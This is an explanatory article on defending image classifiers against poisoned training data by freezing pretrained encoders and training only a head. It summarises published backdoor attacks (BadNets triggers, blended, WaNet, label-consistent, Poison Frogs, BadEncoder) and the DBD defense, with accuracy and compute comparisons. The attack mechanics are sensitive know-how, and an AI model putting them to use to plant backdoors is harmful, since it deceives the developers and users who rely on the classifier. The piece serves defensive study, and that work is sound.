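# Frozen pretrained encoders and linear probing as a defense against poisoned training data

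## How poisoned training data creates a backdoor, and what freezing the encoder changes

An image classifier learns to label pictures from a training set of labelled examples. Good examples are expensive to collect and check, so developers often take them from web scrapes, contractors and public collections that they do not control. Anyone who can put examples into the training set can influence the classifier. Adding or changing training examples for this purpose is called *dataset poisoning*. An attacker can use it to create a *backdoor*, which makes the classifier assign a label of the attacker's choice (the *target class*) to any input that contains a particular pattern (the *trigger*). The classifier still works normally on ordinary inputs.

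Most such classifiers are neural networks, which can be divided into two parts. The *encoder*, which holds most of the layers, turns an input into a feature vector, typically a list of several hundred or a few thousand numbers. The *head* is a small classifier that turns the feature vector into a label. Ordinary training uses the labelled examples to set the weights of both parts. The defense examined here uses an encoder whose weights are already fixed and trains only the head on the suspect data, so poisoned labels never affect the features.

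### One poisoned image, from the edit to the error

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) described the attack that most later work builds on. One of its test cases was a detector for US traffic signs, trained on 8,612 images in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning.

The attacker takes a photograph of a stop sign from that set, pastes a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto the lower part of the sign, and changes the label from "stop" to "speed limit". The attacker then adds the result to the training set, along with other pictures edited in the same way.

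Training then adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss, a number that is high when the network gives the wrong label. At first the network labels the edited picture "stop", which now counts as an error. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, point out that examples the network gets wrong influence each weight update more than examples it gets right, so the edited picture has a large effect. The sign still has the shape, colour and lettering of a stop sign, but every poisoned picture pairs the yellow square with the label "speed limit". Weights that respond to the square by raising the speed-limit score therefore lower the loss on all the poisoned pictures, and they hardly raise it on other pictures, since ordinary signs have no yellow square. Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer of their trained detectors that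 became active only when the trigger was present.

A developer who tests this detector on held-out images will probably not notice the backdoor, because its average accuracy on ordinary signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a detector trained on clean data. When stop signs carried the yellow square, it classified 90.3% of them as speed-limit signs. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

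The attacker in *BadNets* trains the network and can change the training settings as well as the data, so the attack is an imperfect example of dataset poisoning. Turner and colleagues later repeated it by changing only the data. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, 75 poisoned images out of 50,000 were enough. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) attacked face recognition, assuming an attacker who knew neither the model nor the rest of the training data. Adding about 50 images to a set of some 600,000 produced a working backdoor more than 90% of the time.

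### How to measure a backdoor

The *poison rate* is the share of training examples that are poisoned. Researchers calculate it as a share of either the target class or the whole training set, and confusing the two can throw off a comparison by a factor of ten. In CIFAR-10, each class has 5,000 training images, so poisoning 300 images of the target class gives a poison rate of 6% of that class, or 0.6% of the whole set.

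Two further numbers describe the finished classifier. Write $F(x)$ for the label that it gives to input $x$, $T(x)$ for the same input with the trigger added, $t$ for the target class, and $\mathcal{P}$ for the distribution from which clean test inputs $x$ and their true labels $y$ come. *Clean accuracy* is the share of inputs without the trigger that get the right label:

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{P}}\left[F(x) = y\right]$$

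*Attack success rate* is the share of triggered inputs from other classes that get the target class:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{P}}\left[F(T(x)) = t \mid y \neq t\right]$$

The condition $y \neq t$ excludes inputs that already belong to the target class, because classifying them correctly would otherwise count as a success for the attacker. Suppose 100 of 1,000 test images are in the target class. If the classifier assigns the other 900 images to the target class in 810 cases when the trigger is added, the attack success rate is 90%.

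A classifier without a backdoor still has an attack success rate above zero, because it misclassifies some inputs as the target class by ordinary error. If it has ten classes, a clean accuracy of 82%, and evenly spread mistakes, it will assign about 2% of inputs from other classes to the target class. An attack success rate of 2% on such a model is therefore no sign of a backdoor.

### Dirty labels, clean labels and four standard attacks

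In *dirty-label* poisoning, the poisoned images have visibly wrong labels, such as a stop sign labelled "speed limit", so a careful person can catch some of them. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images, used it to rank a CIFAR-10 training set by loss, and inspected the highest-loss images by hand. Among the top 300 or so, they found about 20 of the 100 poisoned images they had planted. That is enough to raise suspicion, but removing only those images would leave most of the poisoned ones in the training set.

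In *clean-label* poisoning, every label looks correct to a human. Adding the trigger to ordinary images of the target class is largely ineffective, because the network can already recognize those images by their content and has little need to rely on the trigger. Even when Turner and colleagues poisoned 25% of the target class this way, the attack success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten possible target classes. Their own attack first makes the images harder to recognize, and 75 poisoned images were then enough to pass 50% for half of the classes.

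Four attacks recur in tests of defenses:

- BadNets puts a small fixed patch on the image and changes the label to the target class.
- The blended attack, from Chen and colleagues, mixes a second picture faintly into the whole image and changes the label.
- WaNet, which Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, introduced, bends the image by a slight, smooth distortion and changes the label.
- The label-consistent attack, from Turner and colleagues, alters images of the target class so that their content is harder to recognize, adds a patch and keeps the correct label.

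Results for WaNet need careful interpretation because Nguyen and Tran gave their attacker total control of training, which someone who only supplies data does not have. In *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2022) used WaNet by poisoning only the data. The original settings failed on a subset of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, so they had to search for new ones.

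### What freezing the encoder changes

*End-to-end training* starts from scratch and fits the encoder and head together on the labelled data. *Fine-tuning* also changes both, but starts from a pretrained encoder. With a *frozen encoder*, only the head changes. If that head is a single layer, the procedure is called *linear probing*. An *MLP head* has several layers with nonlinear steps between them.

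In symbols, let $g_\theta$ be the encoder with weights $\theta$, $f_\phi$ the head with weights $\phi$, and $\ell$ the loss on one example. End-to-end training solves

$$\min_{\theta,\phi} \sum_i \ell\big(f_\phi(g_\theta(x_i)),\, y_i\big)$$

while training on a frozen encoder minimizes the same sum over $\phi$ alone. The labels $y_i$, including the poisoned ones, have no route to $\theta$.

A linear head shows what this takes away from the attacker. It gives each class $c$ a score $w_c \cdot g(x) + b_c$, where $w_c$ is a list of weights and $b_c$ a constant, and the highest score wins. Adding the trigger to an input moves its feature vector by

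$$\delta(x) = g(T(x)) - g(x),$$

the *trigger shift*. The target class $t$ then gains on the true class $y$ by $(w_t - w_y)\cdot\delta(x)$, and it overtakes $y$ once that gain exceeds the lead that $y$ had before. In end-to-end training the poisoned labels act on both factors. They can enlarge the shift, by producing features that respond to the trigger, and they can line the head's weights up with it. With a frozen encoder the shift is settled before anyone uses the labels, and only the weights $w$ can still move. If the encoder gives nearly the same vector to a stop sign with and without a Post-it note, the head has little to work with.

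A trigger can still shift a frozen encoder's features, and the shift may not be small. If the features happen to register yellow squares, the head could use them to detect a yellow-square trigger. An MLP head can also exploit patterns that a linear head cannot.

Huang and colleagues give some direct evidence for the mechanism. They poisoned CIFAR-10 with BadNets and with the label-consistent attack, then trained networks on the poisoned data using either ordinary supervised training or *self-supervised learning*, which trains an encoder without class labels. For the self-supervised training they used SimCLR, which makes two altered views of each image and trains the encoder to give both views similar vectors. The poisoned images formed their own cluster in the feature space after supervised training, but lay close to clean images of their true class after self-supervised training. Labels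 therefore seem to cause the poisoned images to cluster. However, the evidence is a set of two-dimensional plots, which distort distances, so it supports the explanation but doesn't measure how much of the trigger remains in the features.

The encoder in that experiment was trained on the poisoned images without their labels, an arrangement called decoupled training. A developer can also download an encoder that someone else trained on other data. In both cases, the labels of the poisoned images do not affect the encoder.

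Freezing the encoder can weaken other defenses. Many tools for finding poisoned examples look for the separate cluster that these examples form in end-to-end training. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found in *Secure Transfer Learning* that when only the head is trained, the boundary between clean and poisoned examples blurs or disappears, and the tools lose much of the signal they rely on.

### Poisoning with other aims

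Backdoor poisoning is only one kind of data poisoning. NIST, the US standards agency, lists it separately from availability poisoning and targeted poisoning in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Freezing the encoder does not affect all three in the same way.

Availability poisoning lowers the classifier's overall accuracy. It needs no trigger, and a test on clean held-out data can reveal it. Turner and colleagues note that these attacks tend to work on simple models such as linear classifiers, since a large network can memorize the bad examples without losing accuracy on clean ones. A linear head on a frozen encoder is a linear classifier, so linear probing may well be more vulnerable to these attacks than end-to-end training.

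Targeted poisoning makes the classifier err on one test input, which the attacker picks in advance and does not alter. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) froze InceptionV3, a public image network, and retrained only its last layer to tell dogs from fish, using 900 images of each. Adding a single image with a correct-looking label made the classifier mislabel the chosen picture in all 1,099 trials, each with a different target. Overall accuracy fell by an average of only 0.2% from 99.5%.

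The attack's perfect score was partly due to the set-up, as Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge. The last layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 examples to fit, so it could fit any single poisoned image. But when they trained every layer of a different, smaller network, one poisoned image no longer moved the decision boundary, because the early layers adjusted and put that image back among others of its labelled class. The attack then took about 50 poisoned images and succeeded at best 60% of the time. Freezing the network thus made this kind of poisoning easier, at least for an attacker who knew the encoder.

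### Three threats

So far, we have assumed that the encoder itself is sound. Zhang and colleagues drop that assumption and distinguish three cases based on where the attacker put the backdoor.

| Threat | What the attacker controls | What the defender can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned dataset, clean encoder | Some of the labelled training examples | Every image and label, and the feature vectors that a sound encoder gives for them |
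| Poisoned encoder, clean dataset | The encoder's weights, or some of the data behind them | The encoder's weights and outputs, but usually not its original training data; the labelled set holds no trace of the trigger |
| Both poisoned with the same trigger | The encoder and some of the labelled examples | The encoder and the labelled set, with neither a safe reference for checking the other |

The case for freezing applies only to the top row. An encoder can arrive with a backdoor because its maker was dishonest, because a third party modified a clean encoder and uploaded it again, or because someone planted data in the huge unlabelled collections used to train such encoders. Jia, Liu and Gong's *BadEncoder* (2021) demonstrated an *encoder backdoor* that classifiers for several tasks inherit. The attacker has already enlarged the trigger shift, and freezing the weights keeps it large. If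 the labelled data contain the same trigger, the poisoned labels also train the head to respond to that shift. A developer who gets both the model and the data from one dishonest supplier could face this combination, and cleaning only one of them may leave the backdoor working.

Zhang and colleagues assume that an attacker who poisons only the dataset does not know which encoder the developer will use, but this is open to doubt. Shafahi and colleagues assume that the attacker does know, because developers often reuse the same few public networks as feature extractors.

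The assumptions about the defender are strict. The defender may examine and modify both the encoder and the labelled set, but has no separate clean examples and too little computing power to retrain the whole network. The defender also does not know which of the three threats is present, if any. Two attackers, unaware of each other, may even have poisoned the encoder and the data separately, using different triggers and target classes.

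## Choosing where the encoder comes from: computing cost and clean accuracy

A developer can get an encoder in three ways: train it on the suspect images without their labels, train it on images from a trusted source, or download one that another organisation has published. This choice determines most of the computation required. It also limits the classifier's accuracy, because a small head can only separate classes that the encoder's features already distinguish.

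### Training on the suspect images without their labels

Huang and colleagues took the first route in Decoupling-based Backdoor Defense (DBD), a method motivated by their feature-space plots. DBD needs only the poisoned training set, without clean examples or an outside encoder, and works in three stages.

The first stage deletes every label and trains an encoder with SimCLR. From a batch of $N$ images, SimCLR makes $2N$ altered views by cropping, resizing, flipping, recolouring and blurring. Let $z_i$ be the feature vector of view $i$. If views $i$ and $j$ come from the same image, the loss for that pair is

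$$\mathcal{L}_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp\left(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau\right)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp\left(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau\right)}$$

where $k$ runs over the $2N$ views, $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles) and the temperature $\tau$ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. The numerator grows when the two views of one image have similar vectors. The denominator grows when view $i$ also resembles views of other images. A low loss therefore requires matching views to lie close together and everything else to lie further away.

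A batch of two images gives four views. With $\tau = 0.5$, if a view has similarity 0.9 to its partner and 0.1 to each of the other two views, the fraction is $e^{1.8}/(e^{1.8} + 2e^{0.2}) \approx 0.71$ and the loss is about 0.34. If it has similarity 0.1 to all three, the fraction is one third and the loss rises to about 1.10. Huang and colleagues used batches of 512 images, so the loss pushed each view toward one partner and away from 1,022 other views. They also argue that altering the images this heavily damages the trigger, which makes the trigger harder for the encoder to learn.

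In the second stage, the developer restores the labels, freezes the encoder and trains the head on the whole poisoned set. The developer then ranks the training examples by the trained head's loss on each. A poisoned stop sign labeled "speed limit" should get a high loss if it lies among the other stop signs in feature space. DBD keeps the labels of the half with the lowest loss and deletes the labels of the rest.

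The third stage trains the encoder and head together on both halves with MixMatch, a semi-supervised method. MixMatch uses the model's own predictions as provisional labels for the unlabelled images and trains on blends of pairs of images. After each pass through the data, DBD ranks the examples again and selects a new trusted half.

The encoder in a finished DBD classifier was therefore not kept frozen. It was trained on the labels that passed the filter, some of which may be poisoned. DBD's main reported accuracy is for that final model, so it is weak evidence of how well a head on a frozen encoder would do.

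### How much accuracy freezing cost, and why

Huang and colleagues also measured the intermediate versions, so we can see which steps reduced accuracy. They used CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18, a fairly small image network. They poisoned 5% of the whole training set for three attacks and 2.5% of it for the label-consistent attack. The table gives clean accuracy in percent.

| Training method | BadNets | Blended | Label-consistent | WaNet |
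|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, no defense | 94.92 | 94.14 | 94.82 | 94.29 |
| Frozen encoder, ordinary cross-entropy loss | 82.25 | 81.85 | 82.08 | 80.29 |
| Frozen encoder, loss designed for wrong labels | 82.34 | 82.30 | 81.81 | 81.15 |
| Same, then head tuned on the low-loss half only | 78.94 | 78.78 | 77.44 | 78.51 |
| All three stages of DBD | 92.41 | 92.18 | 91.45 | 91.20 |

Under BadNets, freezing the encoder and training the head with cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, cost 12.7 percentage points. The third stage won back about ten of them. (Whether the trigger still worked is a separate matter; the attack success rate fell at both steps.)

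Huang and colleagues give two reasons for the loss of accuracy: the frozen encoder cannot adapt to the classification task, and the poisoned examples act as outliers that disturb the training of the head. Their results suggest that the first reason matters far more. Under BadNets, the low-loss half contained only 8 poisoned images out of 25,000, yet tuning the head on that half lowered accuracy from 82.34% to 78.94%. If poisoned outliers had caused most of the damage, removing nearly all of them should have helped. However, the head also lost half of its training data, including many of the harder examples, which could explain some of the drop.

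The SimCLR loss partly explains why the encoder fell short. It pushes each image away from every other image in the batch, including images of the same class. With ten equally common classes, about 50 of the other 511 images in a batch belong to the same class. End-to-end training would pull those images together, whereas SimCLR relies on their visual similarity to keep them in the same region. A head trained on top of the encoder cannot separate two classes where their features overlap.

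Huang and colleagues also deliberately undertrained the encoder, running 100 epochs (passes through the training set), compared with 1,000 for the encoder in their feature-space plots. They wanted to save computing time and expected the third stage to improve the encoder. The 12.7-point loss therefore applies to one small encoder trained briefly on only 50,000 tiny images. Better encoders lose much less accuracy on the same benchmark.

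The choice of self-supervised method made little difference. When Huang and colleagues replaced SimCLR, the full procedure reached a clean accuracy of 93.01% with MoCo-V2 and 91.98% with BYOL under the BadNets attack.

"Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process" reports that DBD lowers clean accuracy by less than 2% under dirty-label attacks. Its CIFAR-10 results are slightly worse, with drops of 2.5 points for BadNets and 3.1 for WaNet. On a 30-class subset of ImageNet with 38,939 training images, accuracy stayed within about one point of the undefended model's and was sometimes higher. On 9,051 photographs of 30 people's faces, the largest drop was 2.1 points. The full procedure can therefore work on fairly small datasets, at least when there are few classes.

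### What DBD costs to run

Huang and colleagues compare the computation each stage needs with that of standard supervised training. SimCLR needs roughly four times as much, training the head about 60% as much, and MixMatch roughly twice as much. They don't say whether the ratios are for whole training runs or single epochs, and the total depends on this.

If they refer to whole runs, DBD costs $4 + 0.6 + 2 = 6.6$ times as much as ordinary training. If they refer to epochs, the number of epochs in each stage matters. On CIFAR-10, the three stages ran for 100, 10 and 190 epochs, and the supervised model ran for 200. The total is then

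$$\frac{4 \times 100 + 0.6 \times 10 + 2 \times 190}{200} \approx 3.9$$

times the cost of ordinary training. On the ImageNet subset, where the supervised model ran for 90 epochs and the third stage for 80, the same calculation gives about 6.3.

The figure for the head makes the per-epoch reading more likely. If ten epochs of head training took 60% as much computation as a 200-epoch supervised run, each epoch would take twelve times as much as one that updates the entire network. That is hard to believe, because head training only runs the encoder forwards and updates the head. A per-epoch ratio of 60% is plausible.

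On that reading, the compute needed rises quickly as the encoder improves. Running SimCLR for 1,000 epochs would alone take as much compute as 20 supervised runs on CIFAR-10.

The total computation can still be modest. Huang and colleagues ran DBD on one consumer graphics card with 11 GB of memory, adding a second card only for the self-supervised stage on faces. They give no running times, so a developer with a larger dataset would have to estimate the time from a short trial. Each new suspect dataset also requires training a new encoder. Zhang and colleagues leave DBD out of their comparison because it requires training the whole encoder.

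### What a public encoder offers

Downloading an encoder leaves the largest cost with its publisher. Two recent families show the scale.

Meta trained DINOv3 on images alone. *UltraBench 2* (2026), a benchmark for medical ultrasound, reports that the pretraining set held 1.689 billion images from public Instagram posts. According to a copy of Meta's model card hosted by AlphaNeural, training the largest version, which has seven billion weights, took 61,440 hours of Nvidia H100 processor time. Meta then used that model to train a family of smaller ones, including one with 86 million weights.

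Google DeepMind trained SigLIP 2 to match images with the text found alongside them on the web. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) describes training on 40 billion examples, many of them repeats, drawn from a collection of 10 billion images, using up to 2,048 of Google's TPU chips. The published encoders have between 86 million and one billion weights.

The usual test of such encoders is linear probing on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. A DeepLearning.AI summary, *Meta's DINOv3 gets an updated loss term and improved vision performance*, reports 88.4% accuracy for DINOv3 and 87.3% for its predecessor, DINOv2. *DINOv3* (2025), the developers' own paper, puts the model 0.7 to 0.9 points behind two image-text encoders, SigLIP 2 and PE, which implies a little over 89% for those two. That ranking should not decide the choice, because the developers picked the head's settings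 using the same validation images on which they measured accuracy, and the gap nearly disappeared on a fresh set of test images and on a corrected set of labels.

Encoders differ more in accuracy when the test images look unlike the training images. *DINOv3* trained its probes on ordinary ImageNet photographs and tested them on drawings, sculptures and objects in odd positions. DINOv3 beat DINOv2 by about 10 points on artistic renditions, 6 on sketches and 13 on ObjectNet, a collection of deliberately difficult photographs. These gains matter more than another half point on ImageNet for anyone whose inputs will vary after deployment.

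The choice of encoder also depends on the kind of detail a task needs. In another test, the DINOv3 developers trained a linear layer to label every region of a scene, and scored it by the overlap between predicted and true regions. DINOv3 scored 55.9 and SigLIP 2 scored 42.7, although SigLIP 2 was slightly better at classifying whole images. DINOv3 could also do better on a task that depends on a small local feature, such as a scratch on a machine part. That advantage may not carry over to an ordinary classification head, however, because the head gets one feature vector for the whole image, while the test used one for each patch.

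The best published scores usually come from the largest versions of an encoder, which need more computation and memory to process every new image the classifier receives. At two bytes per weight, the weights of the seven-billion-weight DINOv3 take up 14 GB of memory, while those of the 86-million-weight version take up about 0.17 GB. Among the SigLIP 2 encoders, at an image size of 256 by 256 pixels, the smallest standard model scored 79.1% on ImageNet and the largest 84.5%, in a test that used no training labels.

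Smaller models may also come without a ready-made head. Meta published an ImageNet head only for the largest DINOv3 model, so *CanViT* (2026) describes training linear heads for five smaller ones. All five matched or beat the best accuracy Meta had reported for those models on the corrected labels. It therefore seems that developers outside the lab that made an encoder can reach its published accuracy with a head they train themselves.

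Zero-shot classification uses no training labels or images from the suspect dataset, so an attacker can't use that dataset to plant a backdoor. SigLIP 2 includes a text encoder, which lets the classifier pick the class whose written name best matches the image. The largest SigLIP 2 model reached 85.0% this way, about four points below the linear probe. The method depends on classes that people describe in words online, so it would probably do badly at telling apart a manufacturer's internal fault codes. It also doesn't protect the developer from a backdoor in the downloaded encoder.

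A few checked labels per class do not necessarily give higher accuracy than the class names alone. With ten labelled images per ImageNet class, the smaller SigLIP 2 model above reached 73.1%, six points lower than with only the names.

### The gap between linear probing and fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is the obvious alternative to linear probing, and comparing the two shows how much accuracy is lost by leaving the encoder frozen. *Pre-trained Encoders in Self-Supervised Learning Improve Secure and Privacy-preserving Supervised Learning* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2022) makes this comparison using CLIP, an encoder that OpenAI trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP is older than DINOv3 and SigLIP 2 and gives 1,024 numbers per image. Liu and colleagues searched for the best training settings for each method separately, and their training data contained no poison.

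| Accuracy on clean test images (%) | STL-10 | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled training images | 5,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Classes | 10 | 10 | 200 |
| Linear classifier on raw pixels | 35.3 | 43.8 | 6.9 |
| ResNet-18, end-to-end | 75.5 | 95.3 | 51.6 |
| CLIP, linear probing | 98.5 | 95.4 | 75.1 |
| CLIP, fine-tuning | 97.0 | 97.3 | 78.5 |

Fine-tuning the encoder gave higher clean accuracy than freezing it on CIFAR-10 (by 1.9 points) and Tiny-ImageNet (by 3.4), but lower accuracy on STL-10 (by 1.5). Liu and colleagues suspect that STL-10's 5,000 training images were too few to adjust a large encoder without overfitting, or fitting chance patterns in the training set. If they are right, developers with little labelled data lose no accuracy by freezing the encoder.

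Linear probing on CLIP also matched a network trained end-to-end on CIFAR-10, and it was 23 points better on both of the other datasets. The same type of linear classifier got 43.8% on CIFAR-10 when trained on raw pixels, so nearly all of the improvement comes from the features. Freezing an encoder that had learned from 400 million varied images lowered accuracy by about two points compared with fine-tuning. On the same benchmark, DBD's small frozen encoder reached 82%, more than twelve points below end-to-end training. The two experiments also differ in network size and in whether the labels were poisoned, so the ten-point difference does not measure the effect of the pretraining data alone.

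The two-to-three-point gap also may not hold for newer encoders or other tasks. All three benchmarks consist of photographs of common objects and animals, the kind of images that are most common in a web-trained encoder's training data.

### When the task differs from the pretraining images

Zhang and colleagues used much weaker encoders and different tasks. They trained a three-layer MLP head on poisoned datasets, with a clean encoder and no other defense. An encoder pretrained on STL-10 gave a clean accuracy of about 85% on CIFAR-10, as expected, since the two datasets share nearly all their classes. An encoder pretrained on CIFAR-10 gave only 77% to 79% on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. GTSRB has 43 classes, so part of the drop may come from the harder task. A linear head would probably have done no better than the three-layer one.

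Self-supervised encoders may be less accurate on signs and digits because their training can weaken distinctions that matter for those tasks. SimCLR's training loss pushes together the vectors of altered copies of an image, including mirrored ones. Mirroring is harmless for a picture of a cat, but it turns a "turn left" sign into a "turn right" sign. Cropping has a similar effect on digits, since the upper half of an 8 looks much like a 0, and colour changes could weaken the difference between two signs that share a shape. An encoder can still keep some of these distinctions, and a linear head may be able to recover them, so the developer needs to measure accuracy on the actual task.

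Large public encoders can also do poorly on some groups of images. *Who Needs Labels?* (2026) tests a 300-million-weight SigLIP 2 encoder on FMoW, a collection of satellite images labelled by the type of building or land use. The test measures a classifier's accuracy on the group of images where it does worst, such as those from one part of the world. Accuracy on that group was 30.0% with the encoder frozen. Further self-supervised training on images from the task raised it only to 35.1%, and a method that also used the images' metadata raised it only to 36.8%. This measure is deliberately harsh, and average accuracy would be much higher, but worst-group accuracy is what matters to users in that group.

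Pretraining on the right kind of image doesn't guarantee high accuracy either. Meta trained versions of DINOv3 on 493 million satellite images. On six satellite classification tasks, the 300-million-weight version scored from 57.4, for sorting urban areas by local climate zone, to 96.5, for spotting brick kilns, according to the model card hosted by AlphaNeural. The seven-billion-weight version raised the average only from 79.6 to 81.1. When a task is hard for an encoder family, using its largest model may improve the score only slightly.

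Medical images differ even more from Instagram photographs. An ultrasound scan is grey and speckled, and the sign of disease may be a slight change in texture. *UltraBench 2* tests four of the smaller DINOv3 encoders on ultrasound with both probing and fine-tuning. A developer choosing an encoder needs both results, and a high ImageNet score cannot replace them. The probing result shows how accurate a frozen encoder can be on the scans, and the gap between the two results shows how much accuracy the developer gives up by leaving it frozen.

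### Computing the features once

A frozen encoder gives the same vector every time it sees the same image. The developer can therefore run it once over the training set, save the vectors to disk and train the head from the file. For 50,000 images with 1,024 numbers each, at four bytes per number, the file takes up

$$50{,}000 \times 1{,}024 \times 4 = 204{,}800{,}000 \text{ bytes} \approx 205 \text{ MB}.$$

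A laptop can hold all the stored vectors in memory. A linear head for ten classes has only 10,250 weights and biases, so training it on those vectors needs no specialised hardware. *CanViT* trained its DINOv3 heads from stored features, without loading the images or running the encoder during training. DBD's second stage could probably save most of its 60% the same way.

The file stays small because it holds one vector per image. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) saved vectors from many points inside each network. For a batch of 512 images and an 86-million-weight encoder, that came to about 49,000 vectors of 768 numbers, or 144 MiB. At that rate, 50,000 images would need nearly 15 GB. A developer who only wants a classifier rarely needs the intermediate vectors, although some methods for finding poisoned examples compare several layers.

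Random alteration of the training images, a common way to improve accuracy, is harder to combine with stored features because each flipped or cropped version has a different vector. Storing five versions of each image brings the file to about 1 GB, which is still manageable, but the head then trains on the same five versions in every epoch. The developer also has to recompute the whole file after changing the encoder, the image size or the preprocessing. The file needs the same protection as the labels, because someone who can edit the vectors can poison the head without changing any images.

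For a defender, the main benefit is that retraining becomes almost free. After finding suspicious examples, the developer can delete their rows and fit a new head in seconds or minutes. Some defenses also train many heads on different samples of the data. Liu and colleagues measured the difference for an ensemble of 1,000 classifiers on STL-10, which they built in order to prove limits on what poisoned examples could do:

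| Cost of 1,000 classifiers | Linear probing | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | 141 seconds | 1,860 seconds |
| Testing time | 226 seconds | 2,970 seconds |
| Storage | 21.5 MB | 338,000 MB |

With linear probing, all the classifiers share one encoder, which processes each test image once. Fine-tuning gives every classifier its own encoder, and the classifiers together take up 338 GB. Linear probing cuts time about thirteenfold and storage more than ten-thousandfold.

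### When an in-house encoder is worth its price

Training an encoder on trusted images prevents the suspect data from influencing it, which can happen in DBD, and rules out tampering by an outside publisher. The images need no labels, so a trusted collection is easier to assemble. For example, a hospital may have millions of scans from its own machines but only a few thousand diagnoses that a specialist has checked.

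Training *HERO* (2026), an encoder for microscope images of tissue, took about ten days on 32 Nvidia A100 processors, or about 7,680 processor hours. Meta spent eight times as many hours on a newer chip to train the largest DINOv3 model. If an hour on either processor cost two dollars, training would cost about $15,000 for HERO and $123,000 for the DINOv3 model. Neither sum includes failed runs, staff, or collecting and cleaning the images, which may well cost more than the processors.

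A developer building a plain classifier may be able to skip the last 20,000 steps of HERO's training, after checking that accuracy holds up without them. Those steps added a technique from DINOv3 that preserves detail in individual patches, because long training tends to improve the vector for the whole image but degrade the patch vectors. Outlining tumours requires good patch vectors, but giving one label to a whole image may not.

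Pretraining with less compute produces a weaker encoder. The encoders that Zhang and colleagues pretrained on small benchmark collections are fairly typical of low-compute pretraining, and they reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10, ten points below CLIP, which used a simpler head. For ordinary photographs, an in-house encoder will therefore usually take more compute than a public one and perform worse. The reason to build one would have to be security, either because the developer cannot accept the risk of a hidden backdoor in a downloaded encoder or because they expect an attacker to design poison for a particular public encoder.

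Training an encoder in-house makes more sense when the images are unusual, the trusted collection is large and several classifiers can share the encoder. HERO's 7,680 hours would come to 384 per classifier if twenty classifiers shared the encoder. DBD's training time can't be shared this way, because it trains a new encoder for each dataset. For a single classifier on a small suspect dataset, DBD is likely to need much less computing than a large in-house encoder, but its lower accuracy has to be acceptable.

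A middle option is to download a public encoder and continue its self-supervised training on one's own images, as in the FMoW test, which takes less computing than training an encoder from scratch. If those images are trusted, the suspect dataset still has no influence on the encoder, though a backdoor already in the download could survive. If they come from the suspect dataset, the attacker's images shape the encoder much as they do in DBD. Using metadata from the same supplier is riskier still, because anyone who can falsify a label can probably falsify a location or a date, which the training then uses as a kind of label.

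Before paying for adaptation or an in-house encoder, a developer can check in a day or two whether either is needed. The developer first stores the features of a public encoder, fits a linear head to them using the suspect data, and records its accuracy on held-out images with labels that someone has checked. The developer then fine-tunes a copy of the encoder on the same suspect data, records its accuracy on the same images, and deletes the copy, since it may contain a backdoor. If the two accuracies are two or three points apart, a better encoder would improve accuracy little. If they are fifteen points apart, the frozen features lack information that the task requires, and adaptation or an in-house encoder may be worth the money.

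## Whether a head on fixed features still learns the trigger

Freezing the encoder prevents poisoned labels from affecting the features, but the head still trains on those labels and may learn the trigger from the features. Huang and colleagues found attack success rates of 5% to 12%, while Zhang and colleagues found rates of about 90%. Both teams used CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 encoder pretrained with SimCLR, and neither encoder learned from the poisoned labels.

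### Two experiments with opposite results

Huang and colleagues' low figures come from the version of DBD that stops after the second stage. This version freezes the encoder and trains a single linear layer on the whole poisoned set. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Training method | BadNets | Blended | Label-consistent | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, no defense | 100 | 98.25 | 99.19 | 98.64 |
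| DBD with an encoder trained on the poisoned labels | 100 | 99.93 | 98.50 | 98.40 |
| Frozen self-supervised encoder, linear head | 5.20 | 12.19 | 5.87 | 9.48 |

The middle row is a control in which Huang and colleagues trained the encoder on the poisoned labels and left the rest of DBD unchanged. The backdoor survived almost completely, so most of DBD's protection came from the self-supervised encoder.

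The rates in the last row are still higher than the 2% or so that ordinary mistakes would produce at 82% clean accuracy. Part of the excess may come from relabeling rather than the trigger. BadNets, blended and WaNet relabel up to 2,500 images as the target class, which normally has 5,000, so the head becomes more likely to assign that class to any ambiguous image. A tester could separate the two effects by counting how often the same head assigns the target class to the same images without the trigger. Relabeling can't explain the 5.87% for the label-consistent attack, which changes no labels.

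Zhang and colleagues' experiment, which used an encoder trained on 100,000 unlabelled STL-10 photographs, differed in several ways.

| | Huang and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Images used to train the encoder | The poisoned CIFAR-10 images, without labels | STL-10, with no poisoned images |
| Head | One linear layer | Three linear layers |
| Poisoned images (BadNets and blended) | 2,500 | 1,250 |
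| Share of the whole training set | 5% | 2.5% |
| BadNets patch | 2 × 2 pixels | Not given |
| Strength of the blended picture | 10% | Not given |
| Clean accuracy, BadNets / blended | 82.25% / 81.85% | 85.04% / 84.84% |
| Attack success rate, BadNets / blended | 5.20% / 12.19% | 92.21% / 89.12% |

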